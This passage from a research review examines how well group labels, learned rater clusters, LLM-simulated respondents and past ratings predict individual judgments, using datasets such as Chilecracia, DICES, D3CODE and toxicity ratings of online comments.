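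The climate ratings have a different problem. Vitsakis and colleagues treat them as the raters' own opinions on global warming. But Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), who collected the data for *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, asked raters whether the *writer* of each sentence probably thought climate change was a serious concern, and a sceptic and an activist can give the same answer to that question.

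Luo and her co-authors measured the effect of party directly, with a model that separated differences between sentences from differences between raters. They expected sceptics to see more sentences as alarmist and so label more of them as expressing concern. Republicans were slightly more likely to choose that label, at about 1.05 times the rate of other raters. Because the link between party and ratings is so weak, the cluster that is two-thirds Republican may reflect the particular raters in it more than a Republican way of reading. However, the average effect could hide larger differences on particular sentences.

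Luo and her co-authors also asked the raters for their own views on global warming. It would have been better to compare the clusters with these views than with party or education, because the views concern the topic of the sentences.

### Political leaning in policy choices

Choices between policies show more directly what people want. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used data from Chilecracia, a website where Chileans saw two of 90 policy proposals at a time and picked the one they would prioritise. The researchers analysed the first 20 choices of 1,991 adults, who had also placed themselves on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). Of these, 653 were on the left, 503 were on the right, and 835 had chosen the midpoint of 5.

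Their model, DYNAMAP, gives people positions instead of sorting them into clusters. Each person and each proposal is a point on a two-dimensional map. For every choice between two proposals, the model calculates the squared distance from the person to each proposal along each dimension. A small neural network turns these four numbers into a probability that the person chooses the first proposal. Training moves the points until the probabilities fit the choices. Like a preference type, a position summarises how someone chooses, and it depends only on the choices.

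The researchers then trained a classifier to tell left from right among the 1,156 people who had taken a side, and tested it on 347 of them. With only age, sex and region, it was right 51.6% of the time, which is worse than always guessing the larger side (57.3%). Adding the map positions raised its accuracy to 67.4%. The margin of error with 347 people is about five points either way, so the positions do contain some information about politics, but the classifier still got about a third of the people wrong.

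The researchers fitted the model to each person's first 18 choices and tested its predictions on the last two, leaving 3,982 choices for testing.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct predictions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50.0% | – |
| Person's position on the map | 66.2% | 64.7–67.7% |
| Popularity of the two proposals | 67.9% | 66.5–69.3% |
| Sociodemographic facts and the two proposals | 68.7% | 67.2–70.1% |

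The popularity forecast uses the Bradley-Terry model with one score per proposal, so it makes the same prediction for everyone who sees a given pair. It did at least as well as a model given 18 of the person's own choices. The intervals overlap, so the order of the last three rows is uncertain. Sociodemographic facts raised accuracy by less than one point over popularity alone.

### Why a visible leaning may not help prediction

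People's positions reveal their politics but do not improve predictions of their political choices. A simple example shows how this can happen.

Suppose that in every pair of proposals, the same one is more popular on both the left and the right. In half of the pairs, 73% of the left and 63% of the right choose it, and in the other half these figures are reversed. A forecaster who knows nothing about a person should always guess the popular proposal, and will be right 68% of the time. Knowing the person's side doesn't change the guesses or their accuracy, because the same proposal wins on both sides. It slightly improves the forecaster's probabilities, but provides less than 0.01 bits of usable information per choice.

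Inferring someone's side from their choices is easier, because small differences add up over 18 choices. People on the left tend to pick the popular proposal slightly more often in the first kind of pair than in the second, and people on the right tend to do the opposite. Guessing someone's side from this comparison works about 67% of the time. A ten-point gap between left and right is therefore enough to roughly reproduce both Chilean results.

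Chileans on this website apparently agreed about many proposals, and that agreement accounts for most of what can be predicted about their choices. The simulated film ratings of Guimerà and colleagues showed the same pattern when a film's quality mattered more than each group's tastes. Many OpinionQA questions, by contrast, split the two sides, so knowing a respondent's ideology must often have changed the best guess about their answer.

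Despite the Chilean result, a person's earlier choices may still be useful for prediction. Eighteen choices among 90 proposals may be too few to place someone accurately, and DYNAMAP has to learn each proposal's popularity and each person's tastes from the same small dataset. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia did not test popularity and position together, which would show directly whether position improves the forecast. They also compared the forecasts only by accuracy, not by usable information.

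The study includes similar data from the 2022 presidential elections in France (843 adults) and Brazil (434 adults), where the traces of politics are less certain. Most participants who took a side were on the left, so always guessing "left" was right for 81.0% of the French test group and 78.6% of the Brazilian one. The classifier with map positions did worse than that in France, at 77.4%. It did better in Brazil, at 82.1%, but in a test group of 117 that means it classified only four more people correctly. In all three countries the participants were volunteers on a website, and people who volunteer to rank policies may have unusually clear political views.

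### Simulated raters

Researchers could avoid small samples by having a language model answer thousands of questions in the role of thousands of different people. However, these simulated raters differ mainly in the labels that researchers put in the prompt, so preference types learned from their ratings are almost guaranteed to match those labels.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia gave nine open-weight models the same choices as the 1,991 Chileans. Each prompt included a person's age, sex and left-right self-placement, along with the two proposals. The researchers then fitted the same kind of map to the simulated choices and trained the same classifier. Its accuracy at telling left from right was highest for Qwen3-32B, at 92.5%, compared with 67.4% for the real people. The classifier was recovering the self-placement that the researchers had put in the prompt. When they reran three of the models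 without it, accuracy fell to between 52% and 56%, below the 57.3% from always guessing the larger side.

The simulated people also differed far less from one another than the real ones did. The variance of their map positions was between 0.4% and 6.2% of the human variance in Chile, about 9–11% in France and 3–4% in Brazil. This is partly because the prompts contained so little information. The 1,991 Chileans had only 607 different combinations of age, sex and self-placement, and a model set to give its most probable answer will nearly always answer a question the same way for two people with identical profiles. Real people with identical profiles often disagree, so a simulation that leaves out most of that disagreement makes group labels look more informative than they are. Preference types are useful mainly because they can capture this disagreement.

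The simulated people were also inaccurate copies of individuals. Across the nine models, their choices matched the real person's only 51–57% of the time. For the three models that the researchers tested with and without the person's self-placement in the prompt, including it lowered the match by about three percentage points.

The simulation even reversed the political divide. The researchers measured how strongly each proposal divided left from right among the real Chileans and among the simulated ones. For Qwen3-32B, the two measures had a correlation of −0.44, so proposals favoured by the real left tended to be favoured by the simulated right. The original prompt gave political self-placement only as a number out of ten. When the researchers added that 1 meant extreme left and 10 meant extreme right, the correlation rose to +0.41. The classifier had reached its 92.5% with the original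 prompt, so a simulated population can divide clearly into left and right and still misrepresent what each side supports. With the added explanation, the simulated population's variance fell from 6.2% to 1.6% of the human figure.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how much simulated respondents exaggerate the importance of groups. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and asked them to predict each person's answers. Ten questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and 16 came from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries. For each question with an ordered scale, the researchers calculated the share of variation in answers that a group label explains, separately for the real and simulated answers.

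Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' answers on whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' simulated answers. The gap is wider for confidence in banks, where political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation and up to 67% of the simulated variation.

These are extreme cases. For the median combination of question and group in the American survey, the models overstated the share by about 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the form of the prompt. That is still a serious distortion because the true share is often only a few percent. The models also produced large differences between groups that barely differ in reality. In the World Values Survey, people with different levels of education differ by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be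 responsible for providing for people, but in one model's responses the difference was 74 points.

The exaggeration did not come with better predictions. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. It was right 58.9% of the time on the American questions, and no model did better. On the World Values Survey, the models fell 11 to 22 points short of it. If the models had captured something about groups that the table missed, they should have beaten it.

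Larger models have not solved the problem so far. In this benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tested newer models on several surveys and found that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1-Sol, a recent OpenAI model. The comparison is not quite even, because this model answered all of a simulated person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more politically consistent.

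Simulations can also understate group differences. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that on half of the survey questions, models produced claims agreeing with the question whatever demographic profile they received. On such questions, simulated raters would show no group differences even where real ones exist. Because simulations can either overstate or understate differences, researchers cannot correct them by shrinking every difference by a fixed amount. They would need real ratings from the same groups on the same questions to know which correction to apply, and with those ratings they could compare types and groups directly.

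## Safety ratings: clusters that cut across groups which still differ on average

Researchers at Google have collected chatbot safety ratings from many real people and recorded who those people are. In one set of these ratings, an algorithm found clusters that predict ratings well but match none of the recorded groups. Other analyses of data from the same project find that some groups differ on average. These results are compatible because the average differences between groups can be much smaller than the differences among people within each group.

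### The DICES ratings

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. DICES-990 has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 93 raters in India and 80 in the US. DICES-350 has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people in the US. The researchers removed 13 raters from the first set and 19 from the second for poor work, leaving 160 and 104.

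Raters in the larger set answered 24 questions about the chatbot's last reply. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of safety policy. The overall rating is "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any question, "unsure" if they gave no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" otherwise.

This rule magnifies small differences in strictness. Suppose a rater has a 1% chance of answering "yes" to each question, independently of the others. That rater will call 21% of conversations unsafe, while a rater with a 3% chance will call 52% unsafe.

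### What the clusters predict

Sorensen and colleagues applied their value-profile method to DICES-990. As with the survey, they trained on half the raters and tested on the rest.

| Information about the rater | Correct predictions | Usable information (nats per rating) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 0 |
| Education | 71.1% | −0.004 |
| Age | 71.5% | −0.002 |
| Gender | 71.7% | −0.001 |
| Race or ethnicity | 71.6% | 0.000 |
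| Country | 71.6% | 0.002 |
| All five labels | 71.6% | 0.002 |
| One of two clusters | 75.6% | 0.064 |
| One of four clusters | 76.4% | 0.093 |
| One of eight clusters | 76.9% | 0.098 |
| Own value profile (written by Gemini) | 75.7% | 0.074 |
| One past rating | 72.9% | 0.025 |
| Up to 4 past ratings | 75.2% | 0.066 |
| Up to 16 past ratings | 77.0% | 0.105 |

Two clusters keep 60% of the usable information from up to 16 past ratings, and four keep 88%. Country is the most informative label, but a single past rating provides more than ten times as much information. On the political survey, by contrast, the labels together did better than eight clusters.

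Knowing the rater's cluster improves predictions more than reading the conversation does, at least for this decoder. Predictions based only on how common each answer is have an error of 0.742 nats. Adding the conversation lowers the error by 0.074 nats, to 0.668, and adding the rater's cluster, one of four, lowers it by another 0.093.

The comparison again favours the clusters because the algorithm assigned each person to a cluster using about 200 ratings on average, while the decoder that sets the 100% mark used at most 16.

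The labels may also be more predictive than they look. The decoder had only about 80 raters to learn from, and far fewer for most ethnic groups, while the survey decoder had about 5,000 people. Adding raters' education made the decoder's predictions slightly worse, which suggests that it had picked up accidental patterns. The DICES result therefore shows that these labels are nearly useless for prediction after training on about 80 raters, but a bigger pool might reveal modest effects.

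Sorensen and his co-authors compared the four clusters with the labels and found nearly the same mix of people in each cluster, whichever label they looked at. The clusters are cross-cutting, meaning that their demographic make-up is about the same as the whole pool's. The paper again gives a chart but no adjusted Rand index, and the pool is small. If the clusters are similar in size, each has about 40 raters, and the American share of a random set of 40 would typically differ from the pool's by about seven percentage points. The chart could therefore rule out a split like the one between liberals and conservatives in the survey, but not a small imbalance.

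### High and low tolerance

The descriptions of the two clusters differ mainly in how much offensive content a person tolerates. One begins with "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and adds a narrow definition of toxicity and a belief that people are responsible for their own emotional reactions. The other begins with a strong reaction to overt negativity or hate speech and adds sensitivity to harm, even if unintended.

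Further down, both descriptions say that the rater cares more about intent than impact, so this cannot be what separates the clusters. The stricter cluster's description also lists tolerance for bluntness and "inconsistency in application of criteria". The latter is a complaint about the ratings, not a value. The algorithm can only choose whole profiles, so one or two good lines can be enough for a profile to be chosen, even if the rest are wrong or irrelevant.

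With four clusters, the strict description remains, two are tolerant, and a new one is based on the type of content. Under this new description, direct insults and encouragement of illegal acts are toxic, but playful banter and controversial opinions need not be. Going from two clusters to four adds 0.029 nats, less than half the gain from the first two. The clusters therefore seem to capture mostly a general level of tolerance, along with some differences about what kind of content is unsafe.

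### Group differences in DICES

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, looked for group differences in DICES-350, the smaller American set. They start from Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

They calculate this agreement among the members of a group, and a similar figure between members and everyone else. The group association index is the ratio of the two:

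group association index = agreement within the group / agreement with outsiders

An index above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. To test whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculate the index each time.

| Raters in DICES-350 | Number | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
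|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.87 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| Latine | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |

Neither age nor gender had a significant effect on its own, and Latine raters were the only ethnic group to show one. But several combinations of ethnicity and gender stood out. White men agreed with one another unusually often and White women unusually rarely, a difference that is hidden when White raters are analyzed as one group. The men agreed largely because they were lenient, choosing "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe".

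These groups are very small. The indices for all the combinations in the table are significant at the usual 5% level, but only the one for White men, of whom there were nine, remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. Which ethnic group agrees most also depends on the measure. Latine raters agree most by alpha, but Aroyo and her co-authors found that White raters agree most by the share who give the most popular answer.

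None of these groups is close to being a preference type. Even Latine women, the most cohesive group, have an agreement (alpha) of only 0.238. Alpha can be low when one answer is much more common than the others, as "safe" is here, but the groups would still have to be far more cohesive for membership to predict a person's ratings well.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) pooled both DICES sets, which together contain about 101,000 ratings from 252 raters. It used multilevel models, which give every rater and every conversation its own baseline and estimate how the ratings vary with race, gender, age and education. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but the two combined did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were 53.5% less likely to do so than White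 men.

Age had a clear effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. In one passage, older cohorts gave fewer "safe" ratings, while in a chart and the discussion, younger raters gave more "unsafe" ones. The models also have no term for country. Many of the South Asian raters presumably came from the Indian pool, so the effect for South Asian women may partly be a difference between India and the US.

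Asian women stand out in both analyses, but both include the 104 raters of DICES-350, so neither independently confirms the other. Allowing for combinations of characteristics raised the share of variance that the recorded characteristics explain only from 28.1% to 29.7%. Both figures overstate the role of demographics because they include the phase of data collection, which was linked to the largest differences. Both the conversations and the rater pool changed between phases.

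### How large a gap the clusters could miss

Groups can differ on average even when knowing a rater's group barely helps predict their ratings. About 70% of the ratings in DICES-990 fall in the most common category, presumably "safe". As a rough example, suppose raters in one country call 27% of conversations unsafe and raters in the other call 33% unsafe. If the two groups are equally large, knowing a rater's country provides about 0.002 nats of information about a rating, the amount that Sorensen and his co-authors found. The two clusters provide 0.064 nats. For country to provide that much, the two rates would have to differ by about 32 percentage points, for example 14% and 46%.

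The calculation ignores "unsure" answers and differences between conversations, but it gives a sense of scale. A six-point gap between countries could change the verdict on a conversation that divides raters almost evenly. Knowing a rater's country would barely help predict how strict that person is, since both countries would contain many strict and many tolerant raters.

### Cultural zones in eight datasets

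DICES-990 covers only two countries and 160 people. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) wanted to find out whether group differences in safety ratings are generally small. They searched for datasets that record both raters' demographics and where they come from, and only eight of 1,062 candidates qualified. DIVE and CulturalFrames contain ratings of AI-generated images, PRISM and DICES-990 contain ratings of chatbot conversations, and NLPositionality and CREHate contain ratings of hateful or toxic posts. The Severity dataset contains ratings of 66 harmful topics. The largest dataset is *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), in which 4,309 people from 21 countries judged how offensive social media comments are.

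Saakyan and his co-authors used the Inglehart-Welzel map to measure culture at a broader level than single countries. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built the map from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. Together they account for over 70% of the variation between countries in the survey. The map groups countries into cultural zones, partly by history and religion. The Latin American zone, for example, includes both Guatemala and the Philippines.

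Nobody asked these raters the survey's questions, so a rater's zone is a group label, not a stated value. The researchers inferred the zone from where the rater was born or had lived longest, if the dataset recorded this, and otherwise from nationality or current residence. Assuming that a rater from a traditional country holds traditional values would be an ecological fallacy.

The analysis begins with a model that knows nothing about groups:

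rating of item j by rater i = β₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here β₀ is the overall average, uᵢ is how much higher or lower rater i tends to rate than other people, vⱼ is how much higher or lower item j's ratings tend to be, and εᵢⱼ is the remainder. The variance of uᵢ is the rater variance. The researchers then add demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity), cultural zone, or both to the model. For yes-or-no ratings, they use the logistic version of the model.

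They compare the models in two ways. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the larger model fits the data better than expected from adding irrelevant variables. The fall in rater variance measures how much of the difference between people's general rating levels the labels account for. An asterisk in the table marks cases where the fit did not improve significantly.

| Dataset | Raters | Rater variance explained by demographics | Rater variance explained by cultural zone |
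|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | 379 | 4.4%* | 18.4% |
| PRISM | 1,303 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES-990 | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | 505 | 10.5%* | 1.7%* |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | 1,039 | 5.6% | 0.4%* |
| Severity | 1,416 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Average | – | 5.2% | 5.1% |

Demographics improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, and so did cultural zone, but these effects leave about 95% of the rater variance unexplained. The gap between statistical significance and size is clearest in D3CODE, where age and gender are highly significant because there are 153,000 ratings, but explain less than 1% of the variance. The dataset has no information on ethnicity, which may be one reason for the low figure. In NLPositionality, 97% of the raters belonged to a single zone, so an effect of culture would be hard to detect.

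The 18.4% for CulturalFrames probably overstates the effect of the raters' culture. In this dataset, raters judged stereotyping only in images of their own culture. If the image generator produced cruder stereotypes of some cultures than of others, raters from those cultures would report more stereotypes even if everyone applied the same standard. The model cannot separate this effect from a difference between raters. Without CulturalFrames, the average for cultural zone drops from 5.1% to 3.2%.

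Culture and demographics also overlap. Adding zone to a model that already included demographics improved the fit in six datasets, though not the same six as before, and explained another 4.6% of the rater variance on average. In DIVE, zone improved the fit on its own but added nothing once the model included ethnicity. The DIVE raters all lived in the UK or the US, so their country of birth probably correlates closely with their ethnicity. In CREHate, zone improved the fit only after the model included demographics.

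Saakyan and his co-authors also tested combinations by letting the effects of age, gender and ethnicity differ between zones. This improved the fit only in D3CODE. They point out that D3CODE is the largest dataset and the only one that balanced age and gender within each zone, so such effects may have gone undetected in the others.

It is doubtful whether the values on the map explain why the zones predict safety ratings. The researchers also replaced the zones with each country's scores on the map's two axes. In PRISM, zone had predicted the ratings (p = 0.003), but the scores did not (p = 0.65 or higher), so the zones there must capture something that the axes do not, perhaps religion, language or familiarity with chatbots. In DIVE, CREHate and Severity, however, the scores fitted better than the zones.

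In the worked example with A-type and B-type raters, a label that explained 5% of the rater variance would still separate two groups of equal size by about 13 percentage points. DICES-990 allows a comparison with the cluster results because its two zones are the US and India. If the two clusters, 32 points apart, represented all the variation between raters, a country effect of 7.6% would correspond to a gap of about nine points, a little more than the six points suggested by the decoder's 0.002 nats. The two estimates agree well given how crude they are. The countries probably differ by several points, and the clusters by several times as much.

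### Disagreement about particular items

Rater variance captures only some of the ways two groups can differ. The model gives each rater a single number, uᵢ, for how high or low they rate in general, so it measures differences in overall strictness. If a group is stricter than others about some items and more lenient about the rest, those differences can cancel out.

For example, suppose half the items mock religion and half contain swearing. One group calls 70% of the items that mock religion and 30% of the items with swearing unsafe, and the other group does the reverse. Everyone calls half the items unsafe overall, so group membership explains none of the rater variance. Yet someone who knows a rater's group can predict 70% of the ratings correctly, compared with 50% for someone who doesn't. In the model, this disagreement is part of the remainder, εᵢⱼ.

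In one DICES-350 conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person returns. Homan and his co-authors report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters, although they found no clear overall difference between the two groups in their models. They chose this conversation as an illustration, so it does not show how common such disagreements are.

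Their models also let the effect of race depend on how harmful experts considered a conversation. For Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose 33 points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with 11 points for White raters. This finding is based on ten Indigenous raters from very different peoples, including Native Hawaiians and Indigenous Mexicans.

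Saakyan and his co-authors estimate how often cultures disagree about an item, in four steps:

1. They divide the Inglehart-Welzel map into quadrants, according to whether a country scores above or below zero on each axis.
2. For each item, they count the raters from each quadrant and how many of them called it unsafe. They leave out a quadrant if fewer than three of its people rated the item, or if those people were all of the same gender or age group (or, in some datasets, ethnicity).
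3. From these counts they estimate H, the probability that most people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe. If k of n raters called it unsafe, the quadrant's true rate has a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and H is the probability that this rate is above 50%.
4. They multiply the H of one quadrant by (1 − H) for each of the others. If the product is above 0.5, they call the item culturally sensitive, because only that quadrant would probably consider it unsafe.

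The share of items that met this definition was 13.9% in DIVE, 13.1% in DICES-990, 11.1% in CREHate and 10.9% in D3CODE. One D3CODE comment attacks the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. A panel with no raters from the traditional, self-expressive countries would have passed the comment as safe.

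Chance can inflate the 10% figure, however. If three people from each of two quadrants rate an item, two "unsafe" ratings against none are enough to make it culturally sensitive (0.69 × 0.94 = 0.64). If culture made no difference and everyone had a 30% chance of calling any item unsafe, about 17% of items with three raters per quadrant would still count as culturally sensitive. Most items had more raters than that, which lowers the chance rate, but the paper's main analysis doesn't estimate it. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the share of sensitive items to about 3%. The share was also 3% in Severity, where each topic had over 700 raters, but that is only 2 of 66 topics.

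Culturally sensitive items can also arise when one quadrant is slightly stricter about everything, because some items will then have a majority against them only in that quadrant. This probably explains part of the result, since a single quadrant accounts for most of the sensitive items in several datasets. In DICES-990, Indian raters alone objected to 107 of the 130 sensitive conversations, and American raters alone to the other 23. A generally stricter Indian pool could explain the 107 but not the 23. Those 23 are 2.3% of all the conversations, and some of them will be due to chance.

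For these reasons, 10% is probably too high an estimate of how often cultures disagree about specific content, though the definition also misses disagreements that split the quadrants two against two. *D3CODE* took the majority vote in each of its eight regions and measured how much the votes differed. Regions differed most on comments that mention religious, gender or sexual groups, with an average standard deviation of 0.47. But if the votes are yes-or-no, deciding each region's vote by coin toss would give an average of about 0.46. With as few as three raters per region for each comment, a regional majority is a poor guide to what a region thinks.

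More raters per group would settle the question, and language models do not look like a good substitute. Saakyan and his co-authors asked four models to predict each quadrant's verdict. On D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets tested with all four quadrants, none consistently did better than always answering "unsafe". Models they had trained to flag culturally sensitive items did slightly better than that baseline (an F1 score of 0.72 against 0.67), so they might help decide which items to show to more people.

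### Moral concerns, region and demographics

Cultural zones are only a proxy for values, but Davani and her co-authors asked the D3CODE raters about their values directly. After judging the comments, the raters filled in a questionnaire with 36 statements on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewards in line with merit), authority, loyalty and purity. One statement is that everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard.

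The researchers then sorted the raters into six clusters by their answers. The algorithm did not use the offensiveness ratings, so these are clusters of stated values, not preference types. The clusters partly match region. People from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries make up most of the cluster that agreed most strongly with the statements. Most members of the cluster that agreed least come from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and its cultural neighbours).

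Davani and colleagues calculated the group association index for the moral clusters and the regions to see which grouping is associated with similar ratings. Prabhakaran and colleagues did the same for age and gender in the same data.

| Grouping of the D3CODE raters | Range of the index | Groups significantly above 1 | Groups significantly below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight regions | 1.00 to 1.36 | 6 | 0 |
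| Six moral clusters | 0.75 to 1.46 | 1 | 1 |
| Three age groups | 0.85 to 1.07 | 1 | 1 |
| Men and women | 0.98 to 1.02 | 0 | 0 |

Raters from the same region gave similar ratings more reliably than raters with similar moral concerns did. Six of the eight regions were significantly more cohesive than chance, but only one of the six moral clusters was. That cluster has the highest index of all, at 1.46, but the paper describes its members' beliefs inconsistently. One passage says they agreed with the moral statements more than most raters, and another says they scored low on every concern.

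One cluster agreed least with the statements, and its members agreed with outsiders more than with one another about what is offensive (0.75). This may be because people who reject the same principles need not share an alternative. The clusters may also partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires. One cluster scored highest on all six concerns and another lowest on most of them, as we would expect if some people tend to agree with statements regardless of content and others don't.

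Combinations of labels again gave more extreme values. The index was 2.23 among raters over 50 in the Sinosphere and 2.17 among the 41 raters who identified as neither men nor women. These ratios are uncertain because the groups are small and their ratings are spread over more than 4,000 comments, so few members rated the same comments.

Agreement was low within every region and moral cluster. The highest alpha was 0.14 for a region and 0.18 for a moral cluster. People who share a region or a set of moral concerns still disagree about most of what raters in general disagree about, so neither grouping comes close to matching preference types.

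The abstract of *D3CODE* nevertheless says that individual moral values shape the regional differences. The index cannot establish this, because it is calculated separately for region and for moral concerns. A better test would compare people from different regions who have the same moral concerns and check whether the regional gap shrinks.

The index doesn't test prediction either, and stated values may do better on such a test. According to Saakyan and colleagues, a companion paper by the D3CODE team found that moral values predict safety ratings better than aggregate demographics do. That would fit the results here, where age and gender explain less than 1% of the rater variance in D3CODE. But those are weak labels to compare against. Region is a stronger one, and it is much easier to record than answers to 36 questions.

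## Toxicity ratings: predicting one person from labels or from past ratings

Group differences in safety ratings do not show how well a model could predict one person's next rating, or what it would need to know about that person. Researchers have tested this most often on toxicity ratings of online comments. Most use a dataset that Deepak Kumar and colleagues published in 2021, in which 17,280 people in the United States rated the toxicity of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a scale from 0 to 4. Five people rated each comment, and each person typically rated about 20. The raters also reported their demographics, internet use and views on online toxicity.

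Twenty ratings give a model little data on one person's standards. This should favour group labels, because a label such as "aged 25 to 34" lets the model pool the ratings of thousands of people.

### Group layers in a model of individuals

In the 2023 paper where they warned of the ecological fallacy, Orlikowski and colleagues also ran an experiment on these data. They took 111,780 ratings from 5,002 people and simplified them to toxic (2 to 4) or non-toxic (0 or 1). In their starting model, RoBERTa, a small language model, converts each comment into an internal representation, and a separate output layer for each rater uses it to predict that person's rating. Each output layer was trained only on its own rater's ratings, about 17 on average after the researchers set a quarter aside for testing.

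They then inserted a layer for each group between the two parts. With gender, for example, all predictions for women pass through one layer and all predictions for men through another. They tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation, one attribute at a time. In a third version, they shuffled the raters among the groups while keeping the groups' relative sizes. This version controls for model size, since each group layer adds about 590,000 adjustable numbers and a larger model might predict better regardless of what the groups represent.

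The researchers scored the models by macro F1. A category's F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the ratings in that category and is usually right when it predicts the category. Macro F1 averages these scores over the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. A model that always predicts the same answer scores about 41%.

| Group | Raters | Individual layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
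|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,450 | 62.2% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Men | 2,116 | 68.0% | 67.7% | 67.6% |
| Non-binary | 23 | 56.3% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Aged 25–34 | 1,861 | 66.7% | 66.6% | 66.9% |
| Aged 65 or older | 119 | 63.3% | 64.7% | 62.8% |
| Bachelor's degree | 1,879 | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| Below high school | 25 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 60.2% |

Real groups did no better than shuffled ones. The two apparent exceptions, the oldest and the least educated raters, are small groups whose scores varied by about two to five points between runs. After correction for multiple tests, no group showed a significant difference in more than two of the 12 portions of the data on which it was tested.

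The experiment tests whether labels improve predictions once a model has learned from a person's own ratings. Everyone in the test also had ratings in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels help when the model has no other information about a person. It also leaves out combinations of attributes, such as being young, male and without a degree, which might matter more than any single attribute.

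### Labels against identifiers

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, dealt with both gaps. They trained Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, on five datasets of ratings by people in the US. It saw one of four inputs:

- the text alone
- the text and the rater's gender, age, race and education
- the text and an arbitrary number identifying the rater
- the text, the number and the four attributes

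An identifier such as "72" is informative only because it lets the model connect a rating in the test with the same person's ratings in training. Including the identifier therefore gives the model that person's past ratings.

| Task | Texts | Raters | Ratings per rater | Raters in the test of new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | 1,993 tweets | 261 | 48 | 53 |
| Offensiveness | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262 | 50 | 53 |
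| Politeness | 3,718 emails | 506 | 49 | 102 |
| Safety | 350 chatbot conversations | 123 | 350 | 25 |
| Sentiment | 14,071 tweets | 1,481 | 41 | 297 |

The researchers tested each version on new texts rated by people in the training data, and then on ratings from people who were not in it. They repeated the training 30 times with different random seeds, which makes small differences easier to detect.

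For familiar raters, the four attributes improved the predictions a little on all five tasks, and the identifier improved them considerably more. Giving the model both worked no better than the identifier alone. The identifier helped most on texts that divided the raters, where it brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the real one. The researchers repeated the comparison on two of the tasks with another model, Mistral 7B, and the options ranked the same way.

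The paper only plots its scores, on charts that run from 0.20 to 0.50 in macro F1, so even the best models were far from accurate. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give a better idea of the size of the advantage in *You Are What You Annotate*, which used the same sentiment ratings. They gave smaller language models two additional inputs: a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each rater and another that summarises the rater's other ratings. The best combination raised accuracy by 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the language model. With BERT, accuracy rose from 47.1% to 64.6%.

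The gain was much smaller in another dataset that Deng and his co-authors used, in which 819 people rated tweets about Black Lives Matter, elections and Covid-19 for hate speech. The same method added 0.4 to 1.6 points to an accuracy of about 76%. Raters probably differ less consistently on that task.

The safety result in the 2025 study may slightly overstate how well an identifier predicts a person's ratings. The study uses the DICES-350 ratings, and the counts in its description of the training data include all 123 raters, including the 19 whom the dataset's makers removed for poor work. A rater who always gives the same answer is easy to predict from an identifier.

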